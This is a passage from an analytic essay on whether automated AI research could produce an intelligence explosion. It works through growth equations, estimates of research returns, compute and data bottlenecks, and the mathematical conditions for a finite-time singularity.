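Here *L* is research labour and δ (delta) is a constant that stands for the productivity of a researcher. The equation is easier to read after dividing both sides by *A*, which turns the speed of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

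growth rate of *A* = δ × *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

More labour raises the growth rate, and a higher level of software lowers it. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the extra labour helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5. Economists usually take λ to be at most 1, because people working at the same time duplicate each other's efforts and have to coordinate. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) calls this the "stepping-on-toes effect". The exponent β (beta) measures what he calls the "fishing-out effect", in which researchers find the easiest ideas first. If β is 1, each doubling of the software level, *A*, halves the growth rate that the same staff can achieve.

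A fixed number of researchers therefore can't sustain exponential growth when β is above zero. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to growth in the number of researchers.

AI changes where the researchers come from. If AI systems do all of the research, the amount of labour is the amount of hardware, *C*, multiplied by the work that each unit of hardware yields, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

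d*A*/d*t* = δ × (*C* × *A*)^λ × *A*^(1 − β) = δ*C*^λ × *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If the hardware is fixed, δ*C*^λ is constant and only *A* changes on the right-hand side. The *growth exponent*, 1 + λ − β, combines two effects of better software, which supplies more researchers (λ) and leaves them with harder problems (β). The growth rate is proportional to *A*^(λ − β). If λ equals β, the effects cancel and growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as software improves. If λ is larger, the growth rate rises, growth is hyperbolic, and the model has a finite-time singularity. The returns to research effort, *r*, equal λ ÷ β, so these three cases correspond to *r* = 1, *r* < 1 and *r* > 1.

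Two older models are special cases. Kurzweil's equation for knowledge and computing power has λ = β = 1, so it gave exponential growth until he added rising expenditure. Kremer's simplest model, with people in place of AI systems, has λ = 1 and β = 0. Ideas therefore never get harder to find, and the result was the hyperbola. Much of the disagreement between believers and sceptics is therefore about the value of β.

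Forethought calculates what would follow if the first doubling took one month. It ignores the diminishing returns from adding researchers in parallel ("stepping on toes"), which is equivalent to setting λ to 1.

| Doubling of *A* | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 41 days | 30 days | 19 days |
| Third | 55 days | 30 days | 12 days |
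| Fourth | 74 days | 30 days | 7.6 days |
| Fifth | 100 days | 30 days | 4.8 days |

Forethought calls the left-hand column a "fizzle", but software still becomes about 30 times more efficient in ten months. Forethought roughly guesses that this is comparable to the current yearly improvement in the best AI systems, including gains from hardware. So when *r* is below 1, progress is slowing, but possibly from a very high speed.

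Ord uses *r* for the whole growth exponent, 1 + λ − β, whereas Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio λ ÷ β. Both pass 1 at the same point, so either can show whether growth accelerates, but their values generally differ elsewhere. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, for instance, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5. They are especially easy to confuse at the values Chan and colleagues use, because β is almost exactly 1 and the two numbers are 1.386 and 1.39. Here *r* always means the ratio.

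### Holding the pace

Those values are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues combine them with an estimate that software improvements double efficiency about every 4.5 months.

For AI to keep the growth rate constant, research labour has to grow fast enough to offset the rising difficulty of progress. Each doubling of *A* makes further progress about twice as hard (2^1.01 = 2.01). *L*^1.40 has to rise by the same factor, so *L* has to rise by 65%. A company therefore needs 65% more research labour every 4.5 months, or twice as much every 6.2 months, to keep improving its software at the same percentage rate.

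Hiring alone would be unlikely to achieve that, because doubling every 6.2 months means nearly quadrupling the number of researchers each year. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a growth rate for OpenAI's staff between 2022 and 2025 equivalent to about 2.3-fold a year. OpenAI was also adding hardware for experiments, which this version of the equation leaves out. If research were fully automated and hardware stayed fixed, AI labour would double whenever *A* did, so at the current pace it would double every 4.5 months, faster than the required 6.2.

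On these figures, software looks much harder to improve than chips, since each doubling takes 65% more research labour than the last, against 14% for chip density. Forethought reports estimates for *r* of about 5 in the graphics chips that run AI and about 7 in computing hardware over a longer period. These estimates are not strictly comparable with the labour figures, because they count spending on research, including equipment. Still, *r* has apparently been far above 1 in chips for decades without any explosion, because the engineers were people and better chips did not produce more of them. A high *r* leads to acceleration only if the improvements enlarge the workforce that makes them.

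### Raising the pace

On the values that Chan and colleagues use, fully automated research would more than hold the pace. Each doubling of *A* would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so each doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the next ones take 3.4, 2.6 and 2.0 months, and the whole infinite series adds up to 19 months. Most of the change comes near the end:

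| Months since full automation | Growth rate, compared with the start | Software efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 2 times | 6 times |
| 15.2 | 5 times | 62 times |
| 17.1 | 10 times | 370 times |
| 18.8 | 100 times | 130,000 times |
| 19.0 | no finite value | no finite value |

The tenfold figure, reached after about 17 months, is the one Chan and colleagues report. By then, software would have doubled eight and a half times, a 370-fold improvement. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, it would have improved about 14-fold.

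This result does not depend on the last row. The claim that AI will make AI progress ten times faster requires *r* to stay near 1.39 only until software has improved by a factor of 370. If the efficiency of software on given hardware had a ceiling a million times above the starting point, the tenfold acceleration could still happen, but the singularity could not. If the ceiling were only 50 times above the starting point, neither could happen. A critic of the practical claim should therefore ask whether a 370-fold improvement is possible, and whether *r* would stay near 1.39 along the way.

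The dates are less certain than they look because, as Li and colleagues point out, a "doubling time" of 4.5 months could also describe the initial growth rate. Since growth speeds up immediately, the first doubling would then take 3.94 months, the tenfold mark would come after about 15 months, and the model would diverge after 16.65 months.

The starting speed matters more than that. Chan and colleagues start from the current pace, but Forethought expects the arrival of so many AI researchers to shorten the doubling time to perhaps one or two months before any further acceleration. Every interval in the model would then shorten in proportion. If the first doubling took one month, growth would become another ten times faster in less than four months.

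### A suspicious exponent

A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. This is odd, because in their main text Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort and the difficulty of dividing up research as frictions that slow progress, which are reasons for λ to be below 1. Yet they use 1.40 in their supplementary calculation, where they discuss many uncertainties about *r* but not this one. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many studies) that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research input.

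A λ above 1 is possible, since twenty people can sometimes get more than twice as much done as ten if they specialise. It is much harder to believe that this would continue through eight or nine more doublings of a staff already in the millions.

Ho and Whitfill, who made these estimates, admit in a footnote that an exponent above 1 is unrealistic. They say there is too little data to estimate the separate exponents well, but they hope the ratio is more reliable. If it is, the conclusion that progress would accelerate still holds, since it depends only on whether *r* exceeds 1, but the timetable does not, since it depends on the difference between λ and β. The table varies λ while keeping *r* at 1.386 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and β is calculated from the ratio.

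| λ | β | Growth ten times faster after | Improvement in software needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 370 times |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 23 months | 3,900 times |
| 0.50 | 0.36 | 44 months | 15 million times |

With λ at 1, the result is similar but slower. With λ at 0.5, the same *r* produces a tenfold acceleration only after software has become 15 million times as efficient on unchanged hardware, and by then it may well have reached some limit. Two people who agree on *r* can therefore still reasonably disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

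An extreme case also shows that the exponent of 1.40 can't hold in general. If full automation took a company from 2,000 researchers to the equivalent of two million overnight, it would have a thousand times the labour. Raised to the power 1.40, that would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, so the company would get through a year's worth of progress in about half an hour, which nobody expects. Ho and Whitfill note that Jones's equation contains no hard limit on how many people can usefully work in parallel, although researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

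### While people do part of the work

The equation so far describes a company in which AI does all the research. When people still do some of it, better software enlarges only the AI part of the workforce.

A simple way to include this is to suppose that AI accounts for a share *s* of research labour, meaning that 1% more AI labour raises total research labour by *s* times 1%. The growth exponent becomes 1 + *s*λ − β. The growth rate now rises only if *s* is greater than β ÷ λ, which equals 1 ÷ *r*. With the values above, this threshold is 72%.

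Suppose that AI's share is one half. Doubling *A* then raises total research labour by 41%, but keeping progress at the same pace requires a 65% increase. With a constant human staff, progress would slow down even though AI was doing a great deal of useful research. The company could keep the pace constant by adding 36% to its human staff every 4.5 months, which is about 2.3-fold a year and close to OpenAI's actual growth. If AI's share were above 72%, progress would speed up even if the company stopped hiring.

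This share, *s*, is different from the share of code that AI writes. If judgement about which experiments to run is the scarce resource in a laboratory, *s* could be small even if AI writes nearly all of the code.

The formula also assumes that more work on one task can partly make up for less on another, which may be too generous. If AI eliminates nine weeks of a ten-week project, the project still takes one week. Progress becomes ten times faster, but making AI even better at the automated work would not speed it up further. Forethought adds that human researchers could then spend all their time on the remaining part, which would raise the limit but not remove it.

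The share can change, however. AI systems keep taking over new tasks, and each one speeds up progress further. Progress can therefore accelerate during the transition even while the loop is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself, but this speed-up would end if AI stopped taking over new tasks. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks of this kind do not prevent explosive growth in their model as long as automation advances fast enough.

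In one version of their model, Ho and Whitfill treat labour and hardware for experiments as two inputs to research. If the amount of hardware is fixed, the relevant *r* is λ ÷ β multiplied by labour's share of research input.

### More researchers or better ones

After 17 months in the worked example, the company has 370 times as many AI researchers as it began with, but each is only as able as the original ones. Software efficiency is the amount of work the hardware yields, and the equation treats every gain in it as extra workers of the same quality. Ord therefore says the model describes a "labour explosion", and that modelling an intelligence explosion remains to be done.

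The number of researchers, human or AI, and their ability are poor substitutes for each other. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would arguably have little effect on the world. Similarly, Chan and colleagues note that a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. AI companies also seem to value ability more. Forethought observes that developers are generally much more excited by improvements like GPT-4, which could do more than GPT-3.5, than by those like GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper way to do the same things.

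Chan and colleagues try to cover this case too. A more efficient training method lets a company train a more capable model on the same hardware, so *A* could measure training efficiency instead. They assume that a model trained twice as efficiently is worth twice as many researchers, which gives the same equation. They call this assumption potentially questionable, and there is little evidence either way. The loop is stronger than the equation implies if ability is worth more than they assume, and weaker if each extra unit of ability is harder to obtain than the last.

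Ord argues that the labour model is something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could always work on making AI more intelligent when that was more useful than making it cheaper, and having another option shouldn't slow them down. This seems right, but only as a comparison between two models of AI research. A labour model with a λ of 1.40 may overestimate what more labour can do, so a lower bound calculated from it could be too high.

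## Whether the feedback is strong enough: estimates and bottlenecks

Fully automated research speeds up if *r*, the returns to research effort, is above 1 and nothing else slows it down. No company has fully automated its research, so nobody can measure *r* under full automation. Researchers instead estimate it from years when people did nearly all the work.

### Estimating *r* from the past

The method needs only two growth rates. In the growth equation, more labour speeds progress up and better software slows it down. If software has improved at a steady percentage rate, the two effects must have cancelled, which means that λ times the growth rate of research input equals β times the growth rate of software efficiency. Rearranging gives

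*r* = λ ÷ β = growth rate of software efficiency ÷ growth rate of research input

So if research input doubled four times while efficiency doubled five times, *r* is 1.25.

Ho and Whitfill estimated *r* for three subfields of AI research: computer vision (software that interprets images), reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) and language models. They measured research input by counting each field's papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of academic work. They measured output using existing estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen. They then used Bayesian inference, which starts from a wide range of possible values and gives more weight to those that fit the data.

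The table shows their results alongside three others. Tadepalli collected most of these figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) and added a new estimate. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden made their estimate in a 2025 report for Forethought.

| Source | Evidence | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
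| Tadepalli | mainly the computing needed to run language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill's ranges are 90% intervals, and those for chess and for Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals. The six rows are not fully independent evidence, because two cover the same field and the researchers borrow one another's methods and figures.

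A count of language papers is a rough measure of research input because it leaves out relevant work in other fields. Ho and Whitfill give the example of residual connections, a feature of the networks behind today's language models that owes a lot to computer vision research. If the omitted fields grew more slowly than language research, total research input grew more slowly than the paper count, and the true *r* is higher than the estimate, while faster growth in those fields would make it lower.

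The measure of output is no better. Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of software progress for each field, so they had to assume progress was steady. That average is also uncertain. Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 a year by staff growth of 0.86 (both in natural logarithms) to get 1.07. One well-known study found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved every 8.4 months, which would give 1.15. The more recent estimate of 4.5 months, which Chan and colleagues use, would give 2.15. Tadepalli calculates that knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the model's uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing everything else in the model would.

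### Labour and hardware grew together

A bigger problem is that AI companies were buying computing power while they were hiring. In their second approach, Ho and Whitfill estimate that between 2022 and 2025 OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency tripled each year. In natural logarithms these rates are 0.85, 1.3 and 1.1.

The same three numbers give very different values of *r*, depending on how research input is measured. If staff are the only input, *r* is 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.29. But researchers also need hardware for experiments. Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing takes about two thirds of research spending, so they give it two thirds of the weight. By that measure, research input grew faster than staff did, and *r* falls to 0.96.

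Neither figure applies to a software-only loop, where AI labour multiplies but the hardware stays the same. Only a third of the research input grows in that case, so *r* has to be multiplied by a third, which gives 0.32. Ho and Whitfill note that the same correction also brings all of their paper-based estimates below 1.

It also reverses the forecast of a tenfold acceleration. Chan and colleagues say they ignore limits on computing and data in that calculation. If we keep their exponents but give labour only a third of the weight, each doubling of software efficiency takes about 1.46 times as long as the one before. The doublings then take 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months, compared with 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months in the original calculation.

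We can't easily tell from the historical record which version is right. That would take a company that multiplied its researchers while its hardware stayed the same, but the leading companies were expanding both. Some software improvements also bring large gains only when there is a lot of computing power for training. Chan and colleagues mention the transformer, the network design used in most language models, which brings relatively small gains when there is little. Some of the progress credited to better software may therefore come from added computing power, and Chan and colleagues accept that this biases estimates of *r* upwards.

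### Computing power for experiments

The correction by a third assumes that companies can always make up for scarce hardware with more labour, though at a growing cost. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far companies can do this by estimating the *elasticity of substitution*, or how strongly a company shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change.

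If the elasticity is above 1, labour and computing are substitutes. Better ideas and more careful experimental design can then replace additional experiments, so fixed hardware need not prevent an explosion. If the elasticity is below 1, they are complements, and extra researchers have to wait for results. An explosion then occurs in the model only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

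One study uses data on wages, staff numbers, hardware prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. It has 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In the baseline model, the inputs are labour and raw computing power, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes. The alternative model replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

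Both answers rest on the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, so its growing share of costs probably means that it was replacing them. But the largest models grew so quickly that the price of an experiment near their size rose faster than wages. By that measure, computing power became more expensive and still took up a larger share of costs, so research probably can't do without it.

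The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had one press report of how OpenAI split its computing between research and training in 2024, a ratio of 1 to 3, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they admit that this could make the alternative estimate badly wrong. The baseline estimate depends on how they calculate hardware prices, and another method lowers its elasticity from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one moves the elasticity from above 1 to below 1.

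The strength of the feedback depends a lot on whether researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models. Forethought answers the hardware objection by arguing that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute an experiment needs, so the same chips could run more experiments. This helps if small experiments are informative, but much less if they aren't, because a better algorithm also improves the best model the same chips can train, and an experiment at the new level takes as much compute as one at the old level did.

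Researchers already use "scaling laws", formulas fitted to small training runs, to predict the performance of much larger ones, which is some evidence that small experiments are informative. If researchers can learn what they need from a run a thousandth of the full size, they can do a thousand times as many experiments with the same computing power. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but in their model a fixed thousandfold advantage doesn't change whether growth explodes. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small runs. Chan and colleagues think this is plausible but call the evidence on computing mixed, which seems right.

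Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments to more statistics. A company could assign computing budgets to researchers at random and compare what they discover, or take improvements found in small training runs and test them in large ones. But few organisations can afford the training run needed for a test at the largest scale.

If research labour and hardware are complements, the available hardware limits how much extra labour can speed up research, but this does not rule out every intelligence explosion. With an elasticity of substitution near zero, the limit would be close to the present pace, but with an elasticity of 0.6 or 0.7 there could be room for a large, temporary acceleration.

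### Tasks that people still have to do

A similar ceiling appears if AI can't do some of the work. Davidson and colleagues study this problem in a model of the wider economy, where research and automation in one sector make research in other sectors more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

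Several feedback loops can therefore be strong enough together even if each is too weak alone. Suppose, as a made-up example, that research effort must double before software and chips can each double in quality again. If the last doubling of software quality multiplied research effort by 1.5, software alone would fall short. If a doubling of chip quality multiplied effort by another 1.4, the two together would multiply it by 2.1, which is enough.

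This is how their simulation can reach a singularity within six years even though it automates only 5% of the other sectors. The result relies on some large assumptions. In the simulation, software research is already fully automated, so no human task remains to slow it down. Growing output also finances more research, which makes a singularity easier to reach than it would be with fixed hardware and budgets. Finally, they calibrate the simulation to trends in AI progress that may not continue in an economy growing far faster than any on record.

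The finding that fast enough automation overcomes bottlenecks is a useful answer to the claim that a single hard-to-automate task must stop an explosion. But the model assumes the speed of automation, so it can't show whether automation will be that fast in practice.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each loop could sustain acceleration on its own: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. Its arguments are qualitative and draw on mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden, two of Davidson's co-authors, so the odds summarize this approach more than they test it.

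Tadepalli tries to measure whether automation is fast enough. In this model, research consists of many tasks, and AI improves in two ways. It learns to do tasks that only people could do before ("capability"), and it does more work per unit of computing on the tasks it can already do ("efficiency"). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, a company spreads the same hardware over more tasks without getting any more AI labour. A software-driven explosion needs both to improve quickly, and each has its own version of *r*, which must be above 1.

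In this model, people always do some of the research, but their share can keep shrinking. If research moves only as fast as its slowest task and people must do 10% of the work, AI can make research at most ten times faster. If their share falls to 1%, the limit rises to a hundred times. Human work always limits the speed of research, but that limit may rise fast enough not to matter.

Nobody outside the companies has a full list of their research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the human share of the work indirectly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their *time horizon*, the length of task (in the time a skilled person needs) that a system completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. Under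 that assumption, the lengths of the 96 tasks in METR's test imply that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work people still have to do.

On these figures the capability returns are 3.45, well above 1, and the efficiency returns are 1.07, as shown in the table. Hard-to-automate tasks therefore look like less of an obstacle than the supply of AI labour. In this model, the capability returns stay above 1 when any single input varies within its range. They fall to about 1.35 if tasks can't compensate for one another at all, and to about 1.38 if long tasks are as common as Tadepalli's range allows. Changing two inputs together can bring them below 1, for example if tasks can't compensate for one another and software accounts for only 31% of the growth in time horizons.

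I put less weight on the inference from METR's tasks to a company's research. METR needed tasks with a clear beginning, end and score. Choosing a research direction for the next year has none of these, and if much of the important work is like that, AI systems with longer horizons may automate less of it than the formula implies. When Tadepalli varies all the inputs, both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the computing power used for experiments.

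### Data, training time and parallel work

AI companies have trained their models largely on text from the internet and on examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got around this by having models make many attempts at a problem and learn from the correct ones. This method suits AI research fairly well, since an AI agent can change a training program, run it and check whether the result is better. It suits biology less, because the feedback often comes from slow and expensive laboratory work.

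A shortage of data is therefore more likely to limit the range of subjects in which AI improves than to stop the loop. But solving the data problem with better training methods requires experiments, which use hardware, so it could make the computing problem worse. Ho and Whitfill add that their equation has no separate term for data. They would consider an explosion less likely if most past software progress turned out to have come from better data, although AI systems can also filter data and devise new practice problems.

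Training also takes time. The longest runs last three months or more, whereas the third doubling in the worked example takes only 2.6 months. A company could use a doubling of training efficiency to train an equally good model in half the time, or a better model in the same time, but it can't get the full benefit of both. Forethought expects efficiency gains to shorten runs progressively. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could also keep improving one model after its main training run. They have no direct evidence of how much either method would help.

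Finally, some experiments have to happen in sequence because each depends on the result of the one before, and Jones's equation does not account for this. Ho and Whitfill describe an alternative by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the current quality of software limits how much additional researchers can achieve. This alternative is more realistic but harder to estimate. If, for example, no number of researchers could double software efficiency in less than a month, progress could still become 4.5 times as fast as a doubling every 4.5 months, but it would then be exponential, with no singularity.

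### Do diminishing returns settle the matter?

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that they nearly do. Like Ord, he compares the search for ideas to fishing, but from a pond that nobody restocks. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 1991, rich countries increased spending on agricultural research by over 60%, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Returns to research on computer chips have also fallen.

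Thorstad doesn't think that AI researchers would avoid the problem of ideas getting harder to find. They might remember more than people and learn faster, but the easier ideas would already have been found. He adds that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

This establishes that β is above zero, which the models of an explosion already assume. An explosion depends on whether the supply of research grows faster than its productivity falls. Growth in research labour compounds over many rounds too. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that his claim concerns what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI can supply. To rule out an explosion through diminishing returns alone, he would need to show that *r* is below 1, and the estimates don't show that.

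Thorstad's criticism works better against Bostrom, who described the growth of machine intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. Bostrom gave several reasons to expect recalcitrance to stay low, and Thorstad argues convincingly that they are weak. The newer argument can hold even if improvement gets much harder, provided that design effort grows faster still.

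Thorstad also has a stronger case when he questions how long the acceleration could last. An estimate of *r* describes the range of software that researchers have already explored, and the easiest discoveries may run out early in a feedback loop. He is arguing against a hypothesis in which machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and the more growth this requires, the more chances there are for it to stall. A tenfold acceleration requires much less. In one of his examples, speeding up nine tenths of a process, however much, makes the whole at most ten times faster. That limit would rule out a singularity, but a tenfold increase in the pace of AI progress would still be an intelligence explosion in the sense Chan and colleagues use.

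### The overall judgement

Chan and colleagues conclude that there is "a coherent pathway to a software-driven intelligence explosion" that fits the existing evidence. They call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, and they don't claim that an explosion is more likely than not. They also think automation has not yet raised productivity enough to trigger one, though newer systems are probably getting close. They base this on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which studies when AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human labour, training hardware or other outside inputs.

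This modest conclusion is hard to reject because the evidence doesn't rule out an explosion. But one could reasonably reject the more optimistic reading that automation will probably overcome the obstacles. If important discoveries need experiments at the scale of the largest models, Whitfill and Wu's alternative estimate is weak evidence against that reading. If computing accounts for two thirds of the work in AI research, all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates put *r* below 1. And someone who, like Thorstad, regards sustained explosive growth as an extraordinary claim has little reason to change their mind because of a few estimates whose ranges mostly include 1.

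Most of these calculations may also understate the feedback, because they hold hardware fixed, which companies are unlikely to do. Cunningham and colleagues note that higher output could pay for more computing and data, which might relieve the shortages that would otherwise break the loop. Overall progress could then accelerate even if *r* for software alone were somewhat below 1, at a pace that would depend partly on how quickly people can build chip factories and data centres.

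## When accelerating growth becomes a singularity in the mathematical sense

In the power-law equation for AI research, if *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises and the model reaches infinity at a definite date. But growth can accelerate forever and still be finite at every date, as in the super-exponential column of the first section's table. Ord traces the equation's link between acceleration and infinity to two simplifications. The equation raises software efficiency, *A*, to a fixed power, and it assumes that going around the feedback loop takes no time. Without those simplifications, a rising growth rate is not enough for a singularity.

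### How long it takes to reach infinity

Suppose only that the speed of improvement depends on the current level of *A*. Any formula will do, so call it *f*(*A*):

d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*)

A driver doing 50 kilometres an hour needs a fiftieth of an hour for each kilometre. In the same way, each small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*). Adding up these times over the whole climb gives the time *T* that it takes to get from the starting level, *A*₀, to infinity:

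*T* = ∫ d*A* ÷ *f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to ∞

If *T* is finite, the model has a singularity at that time. If *T* is infinite, *A* still passes every level eventually, but there is no date by which it has passed them all. Ord calls the requirement that this integral be finite the *blow-up condition*. The speed must also stay above zero at every level, since *A* would never get past a level where progress stopped.

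The table applies this to three formulas. In each, *A* starts at 2, and the constant in front of the formula makes the first doubling take a year.

| | *f* proportional to *A* | *f* proportional to *A* log *A* | *f* proportional to *A*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 12 months | 7.0 months | 6 months |
| Third | 12 months | 5.0 months | 3 months |
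| Fourth | 12 months | 3.9 months | 1.5 months |
| Hundredth | 12 months | 5 days | almost no time |
| First hundred together | 100 years | 6.7 years | 2 years |
| First million together | a million years | 20 years | 2 years |
| All of them | never | never | 2 years |

The left-hand column shows exponential growth and the right-hand one shows hyperbolic growth. In the middle column, the doubling time shrinks toward zero, so growth is super-exponential, but it doesn't shrink fast enough to produce a singularity. Successive doubling times fall roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series eventually passes any number, though very slowly. This is called doubly exponential growth, and it means *A* gets squared every year: 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536.

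A rising growth rate therefore doesn't prove that there will be a singularity. Ord's example is a system that improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. After two years it would be about 80 million times better than at the start, but it would not reach infinity on any date.

Different growth formulas can give very different results within a few years. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, assumes that the growth rate of AI is proportional to the intelligence of whoever designs it. While people do the designing, their intelligence is constant and growth is exponential. Once AI is as intelligent as its designers, it takes over the designing, and growth becomes proportional to *A*², where *A* is the AI's intelligence. Suppose people start out 100 times as intelligent as machines, and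 machine intelligence doubles every 18 months. The machines catch up after ten years, and the singularity follows 2.16 years later. If the growth rate depends instead on the logarithm of the designer's intelligence, Kendiukhov finds no singularity. With the same growth rate at the handover, machines would be only about three times as intelligent as people on the date when the first version reaches infinity. If people had kept doing the designing, machines would be 2.7 times as intelligent as people on that date.

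Nobody knows how to measure intelligence on such a scale, and Kendiukhov uses the numbers only to show how the model works. Still, in the model, "AI takes over the design of AI" describes both a case where intelligence becomes infinite in two years and one where it hardly changes in that time.

### Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec

The roboticist Hans Moravec reached a singularity from a different starting point. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each additional unit of knowledge, *W*, multiplies the speed of computers, *V*, by the same factor, so that *V* = e^*W*. If people add to knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, which is Moore's law. If computers do the research instead, at a rate proportional to their speed, then

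d*W*/d*t* = e^*W*, which gives *V* = 1 ÷ (1 − *t*)

Both quantities diverge when *t* reaches 1. Kurzweil's model relates the same two quantities but gives only exponential growth, because it makes computer speed proportional to knowledge. The two models differ in how much new knowledge increases computer speed, and that one assumption determines whether there is a singularity.

Kurzweil, Vinge and Moravec discussed the mathematics together in 2003. In a note from October of that year, Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, describes a discussion of growth exponents between 1 and 2. An exponent of 1 gave exponential growth, and he was surprised that merely raising it to 2 produced a singularity. In fact any exponent above 1 produces one. If the exponent is (*n* + 1)/*n* and the quantity starts at 1, the solution is

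*x* = (*n* ÷ (*n* − *t*))^*n*

and it diverges when *t* = *n*. (The unit of time is the time in which the quantity would grow 2.7-fold at its initial rate.) With an exponent of 2, the singularity comes at time 1. With 1.1 it comes at time 10, and with 1.01 at time 100.

With an exponent of 1.01, the quantity grows about 38,000-fold by time 10, compared with 22,000-fold under exponential growth, a modest difference after so much growth. By time 50, halfway to the singularity, it has grown by a factor of about 10^30, and few people would trust any equation about computers that far. The singularity therefore depends on values of *x* beyond the range where the equation is likely to apply.

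Kurzweil, the person most closely associated with "the singularity", rejected a singularity in the mathematical sense. Ord reports that Kurzweil thought growth proportional to *A* log *A* was more plausible than growth with an exponent above 1, because it avoids a vertical asymptote. He found it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world, and he believed the long-run data already showed doubly exponential growth.

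His premise is right, but it gives little support to his preferred formula. A quantity that starts at 2 and is squared every year exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe after nine years. If a finite world rules out the hyperbola, it rules out this curve almost as soon. Both formulas must fail at some point, and the finiteness of the world doesn't help us decide which is better before then.

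Kurzweil gave a better argument for *A* log *A*, which Ord found independently. Suppose *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes a little more when there are more colleagues to learn from, in proportion to log *A*. Their total contribution is then proportional to *A* log *A*. But Ord admits that only a narrow range of assumptions gives this kind of growth. If the logarithm is squared, the singularity returns, and if researchers get in each other's way or new ideas get harder to find, growth can easily be too slow. As long as the loop takes no time, growth that accelerates for ever without a singularity is close to a mathematical curiosity.

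### A loop takes time

When somebody holds a microphone near a loudspeaker, the sound loops between them and gets louder each time. The volume seems to rise smoothly, but each loop takes a moment. With the microphone 30 metres away, the volume would rise in steps about a tenth of a second apart.

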